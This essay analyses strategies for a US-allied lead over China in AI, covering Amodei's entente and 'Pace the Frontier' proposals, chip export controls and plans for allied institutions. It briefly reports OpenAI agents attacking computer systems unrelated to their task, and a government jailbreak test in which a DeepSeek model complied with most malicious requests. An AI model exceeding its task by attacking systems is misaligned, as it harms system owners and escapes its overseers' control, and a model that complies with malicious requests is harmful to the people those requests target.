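Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI (quoted in Tegmark, 2024, *The Hopium Wars*). It would secure its own supply chain, expand quickly, and keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would do better to accept this offer than to compete.

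That essay was more concerned with protecting democracy than with slowing down, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) connects a lead over China to safety. It argues that when American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give them "breathing room" to set rules. To slow the race, they would have to win that lead, hold it, use it for safety and turn it into an agreement with China.

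Winning a lead looks most feasible in chips. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the US Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and that it lagged meaningfully only in its ability to make enough AI chips.

Holding the lead may be harder, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities much faster than it can build a chip factory. Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and increasingly use their models to build better ones. Even so, copying could shrink the allies' lead in models to months while they stayed years ahead in chips.

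Nothing would oblige the allies to use a lead over China for safety. Fujimoto and Benz recount that American policy in the 1940s and 1950s focused on preserving the country's large advantage in nuclear weapons, partly by building many more of them. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published with expert comments, likewise describes a race for "global dominance". American companies also compete with each other, and as the race model showed, a company just ahead of a domestic competitor has little room for caution, however far behind China is.

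The nuclear record also makes it doubtful that being behind would lead China to accept terms. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to put atomic energy under international control and give up its own weapons once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the era of arms control began only after the United States had lost much of its advantage. The Washington Conference fits the entente argument better, since Japan could hardly afford to keep up with the United States and accepted a smaller fleet. AI is also easier to share than a bomb, so a coalition would have more to offer.

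### A race to something nobody controls

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the strategy for reasons that don't depend on one's view of China. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that if they race to build it, "the only winners will be machines". By that reasoning, an alliance that pooled its chips and engineers would only reach the danger sooner.

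Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, such as discovering new drugs. Each government would protect itself by setting safety standards that its own companies could not meet with an uncontrollable AGI, since such a system would threaten its home country as much as any other. The United States and China could then work together to stop anyone else from building one. This requires less trust than an ordinary arms control treaty, but leaders in both countries would have to believe that the danger was real.

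Anthropic's case for a lead rests partly on how carefully each side works. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But a laboratory can test a model without publishing the results, and refusing malicious users is a different problem from keeping control of a very capable system. Tegmark's argument is about keeping control, and no company in either country has a proven way to do that.

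The value of a lead depends on how hard that problem is. If engineers could solve it with one more year of work, a lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough. If they need twenty years, or don't know where to start, the leader would use up its lead and still face the same choice.

Current Affairs, an American magazine, objects to the word "entente" because Britain, France and Russia formed the Triple Entente before the First World War. It also criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The comparison with 1914 is imperfect, since Amodei wants a coalition far stronger than its adversary, whereas the two blocs of 1914 were fairly evenly matched. But in both cases, the side that expected to fall behind had a reason to act early.

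### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules for deliberately slowing this research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement mentions neither China nor American allies.

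In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

The plan in the essay has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. For example, competition law can forbid competitors from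 agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed American legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first. The plan was to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

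| | Role of allies | Approach to China |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Not mentioned, apart from an "international effort" | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, September | Democracies agree on standards and limits | Seek coordination, but keep chips from China |
| Amodei, November | Democratic governments and industry govern the pace together | Coordinate on safety, keep export controls, no pause |

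Amodei's plan gives allies a small role. Nearly all the frontier companies in democratic countries are American, so the US government could set limits for most of them. Britain has some authority because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other allies would help mainly by adopting the same rules, so that companies could not avoid American limits by training models abroad.

Companies could have a strong incentive to move to an ally that let them build and train sooner, even without a subsidy. The Carnegie Endowment modelled the finances of large AI data centres in June 2026 and found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of the price of electricity. Carnegie also argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and recommends that several pool their power supplies, capital and industries. Such a coalition would have more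 control over where companies build, but it would also build faster.

### Gift to China or gift to Anthropic?

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei's September essay quickly won support from his competitors at the head of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

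Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it would help Beijing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, thought Amodei was agitating for a cold war over AI.

Others doubted that Amodei was the right person to propose it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between companies is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would therefore benefit from a slowdown that kept every company in its current place.

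This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Small companies would find audits and risk assessments hardest to afford, so requiring them could protect Anthropic from new competitors. A limit on the pace of the most advanced research would apply first to the leading companies, including Anthropic. Neither point shows whether a slowdown would let China catch up.

### How long could the leader wait?

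*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. The lead therefore gives the allies a limited amount of time for slowing down, which they can use only once.

By December 2026, the American lead looked small. Raschka calculated that the best published Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones on general tests. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months for models with published weights (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Both figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may have some too.

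The November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. The table shows how many complete waits would fit within each lead if every wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese companies never waited.

| Lead | Waits of 90 days | Waits of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 months | 2 | 3 |
| 12 months | 4 | 6 |
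| 24 months | 8 | 12 |

With a three-month lead, American companies could pause once before losing it. This is why Amodei wants both a slowdown and tighter chip controls.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the two sides do not advance independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of training their models on American models' answers, a method known as distillation. If they depend on it as much as Anthropic believes, slower American releases would also slow them down. American companies could also do other useful work while they waited. But the budget would run out faster if researchers left for China or another country with fewer limits.

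Bauschard questions whether a lead measured in months means much. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories, cars and hospitals. Military strength also depends on the capacity to build drones. A government that treated every new Chinese model as a sign that it had lost its lead would speed up unnecessarily.

### Keeping technology from a rival

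Allies can also try to lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. During the Cold War, they did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members were Japan and nearly all the NATO allies, and Australia joined near the end. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian goods that they would not sell freely to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Exceptions needed unanimous consent, and each government enforced the rules under its own laws.

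CoCom's members often disagreed about how strict to be. During the Korean War, they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. In 1957, Britain dropped the extra restrictions against American wishes because it wanted the business, and other allies followed. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, evaded the controls to supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment. American officials believed the equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

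The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing, and its engineers spent much of their effort copying IBM's designs. CoCom's export controls probably contributed to this lag, but so did central planning, which gave factories little reason to innovate. The controls did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. So when the United States decided to restrict China's access to advanced chips, it had no allied committee to work through. In October 2022 it acted alone, limiting sales of AI chips and the tools to make them.

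American controls could not work for long without the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking tools. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government had already kept those from China under American pressure. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more equipment. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Dutch began to require them for some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines in September.

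Their agreement is a clear case of allies adopting a patron's policy at a commercial cost. It also gave China several months' warning. Chinese companies bought what they still could, and in early 2024 nearly half of ASML's machine sales by value went to China.

### Did the controls widen the lead?

Controls have a visible effect on chips. An analysis cited by Anthropic estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage could halve without Huawei's output falling if Nvidia's output doubled. Another study found that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China.

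Export controls may backfire by pushing Chinese companies to replace Western technology. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that these companies began to build their own supply chain when President Biden cut them off from Western suppliers. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made working chips.

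Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. That is true, and it shows that Beijing wanted independence anyway. But the controls also gave Huawei customers that had little reason to buy its chips while they could buy Nvidia's best.

Both sides can be right over different periods. Export controls seem to have left China short of chips in the 2020s, and executives at Chinese AI companies name the shortage as a chief constraint. But the controls have probably also hastened the day China can do without foreign suppliers. Whether they help the allies overall depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. The controls will have delayed China when it mattered if those systems arrive before Chinese factories catch up, but if they arrive in the late 2030s, the allies may have lost their best means of pressure too early.

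The effect on models is much less clear. Published Chinese models trail American ones by only months, although China has a small fraction of the chips. Anthropic attributes the small gap to leaks in the controls, distillation and Chinese talent. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips and not their use from abroad. Without controls, the gap might have been smaller still, or China might have been ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from tighter rules, so its explanation needs support from sources with less at stake.

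Southeast Asia also shows the limits of a small coalition. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can control who buys chipmaking machines, but stopping Chinese companies from renting computers in Malaysia would require Malaysia's help or a change in American law. Adding a country to the coalition would close another way around the controls, but its government might want exceptions.

### How China and Russia have responded

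China opposed technology blocs before Amodei proposed the entente. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 rejects "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. Beijing has also responded to export controls with its own. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

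Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay as if it were American policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

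These comments appeared in state media and may be partly meant to weaken support for export controls. But Xiang describes the plan accurately. Amodei does want to cooperate with China on safety while keeping it behind in AI, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude the same.

China is also building an institution. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to countries that the American controls leave out. The organization would not be a military alliance, and nothing in the proposal would require China to slow down.

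Russia has less to contribute to frontier AI, but it gives China a partner in diplomacy. In February 2024, the Russian foreign ministry reported that officials from both countries had met in Beijing to discuss military uses of AI and had found their approaches close. At the end of that year, President Putin told the Russian government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to deepen cooperation with China on AI. These steps fall far short of a joint weapons programme. But if an American-led bloc pushed China to share military AI with Russia, the allies would face a second capable opponent, and any agreement might need Russia's consent too.

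### Plans for allied institutions

Some proposals would let an allied coalition admit other countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. Under this proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

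Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes combining four institutions. Each country would regulate its own companies, and an international agency would check that it did. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed these checks could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

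Chips make this more practical than it sounds. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspectors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that responded too late might be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn whether companies were using their chips, but not what they were computing.

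Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing many more chips, and accepts that the plan would be much less compelling otherwise. The small gap between Chinese and American models is some reason to doubt that assumption. The order of steps is also a problem. The joint project would begin as a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks it could be less adversarial than a purely national project, but China would see its competitors combining their projects for years before they sought an agreement with it.

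A joint project would also need allies to trust its purpose. The Hoover Institution (2024) argued that an American agenda for frontier AI had to serve the whole coalition's security, because other leaders would also put their own countries first. Allies would probably ask for a share of control before giving up their own projects.

Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers ban the development of superintelligence among themselves and use their combined economic power to press the United States and China to accept the same limits. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold equipment that American companies need. But it would then be threatening the United States, which protects several of its members, so an exposed ally such as South Korea would have good reason to stay out.

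*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) proposes a gentler role for South Korea, Singapore and India. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so countries with technical skill and ties to both could audit and certify systems for them. Singapore and India might do this more credibly than South Korea, which hosts American troops. But no outside auditor can yet prove that a model is safe, and both powers would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most closely guarded technology.

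### Would a bloc make a bargain easier?

A united coalition could simplify negotiations. Beijing could deal with one partner instead of a dozen, and would not have to worry that a Japanese or French project would continue after the Americans had stopped. The coalition could also offer and enforce more than any one member could alone, because its members control most of the chip supply chain.

So far, however, the United States and China have reached their agreements on AI without a bloc. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Around Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in the November essay. Neither agreement limits how capable AI may become. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that such confidence-building measures, which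 reduce risk through openness without setting limits, may suit the present better than full arms control. Two governments can arrange a hotline by themselves, but for a limit on training, Washington would need allies to apply it to their own companies and to help track chips.

The same unity would give China more to fear. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before they reached it. German leaders reasoned similarly in 1914. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a proposal for deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. So even if the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain made American developers more careful, they could also make Chinese leaders more desperate.

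NATO's dual-track decision of 1979 suggests how a bloc might handle this, because NATO was willing to give up its new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Amodei's plan also combines pressure with an offer of talks, but it keeps the export controls in place whatever China agrees to. That leaves Beijing with less reason to accept limits, since it would slow down and still be short of chips. Belfield's chip agreement offers more, because a country that accepted inspections could buy the chips it now has to smuggle or do without. The allies could not take the chips back if China later expelled the inspectors, but they could reduce that risk by delivering a limited number at a time, as China met each condition. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have not publicly made such an offer.
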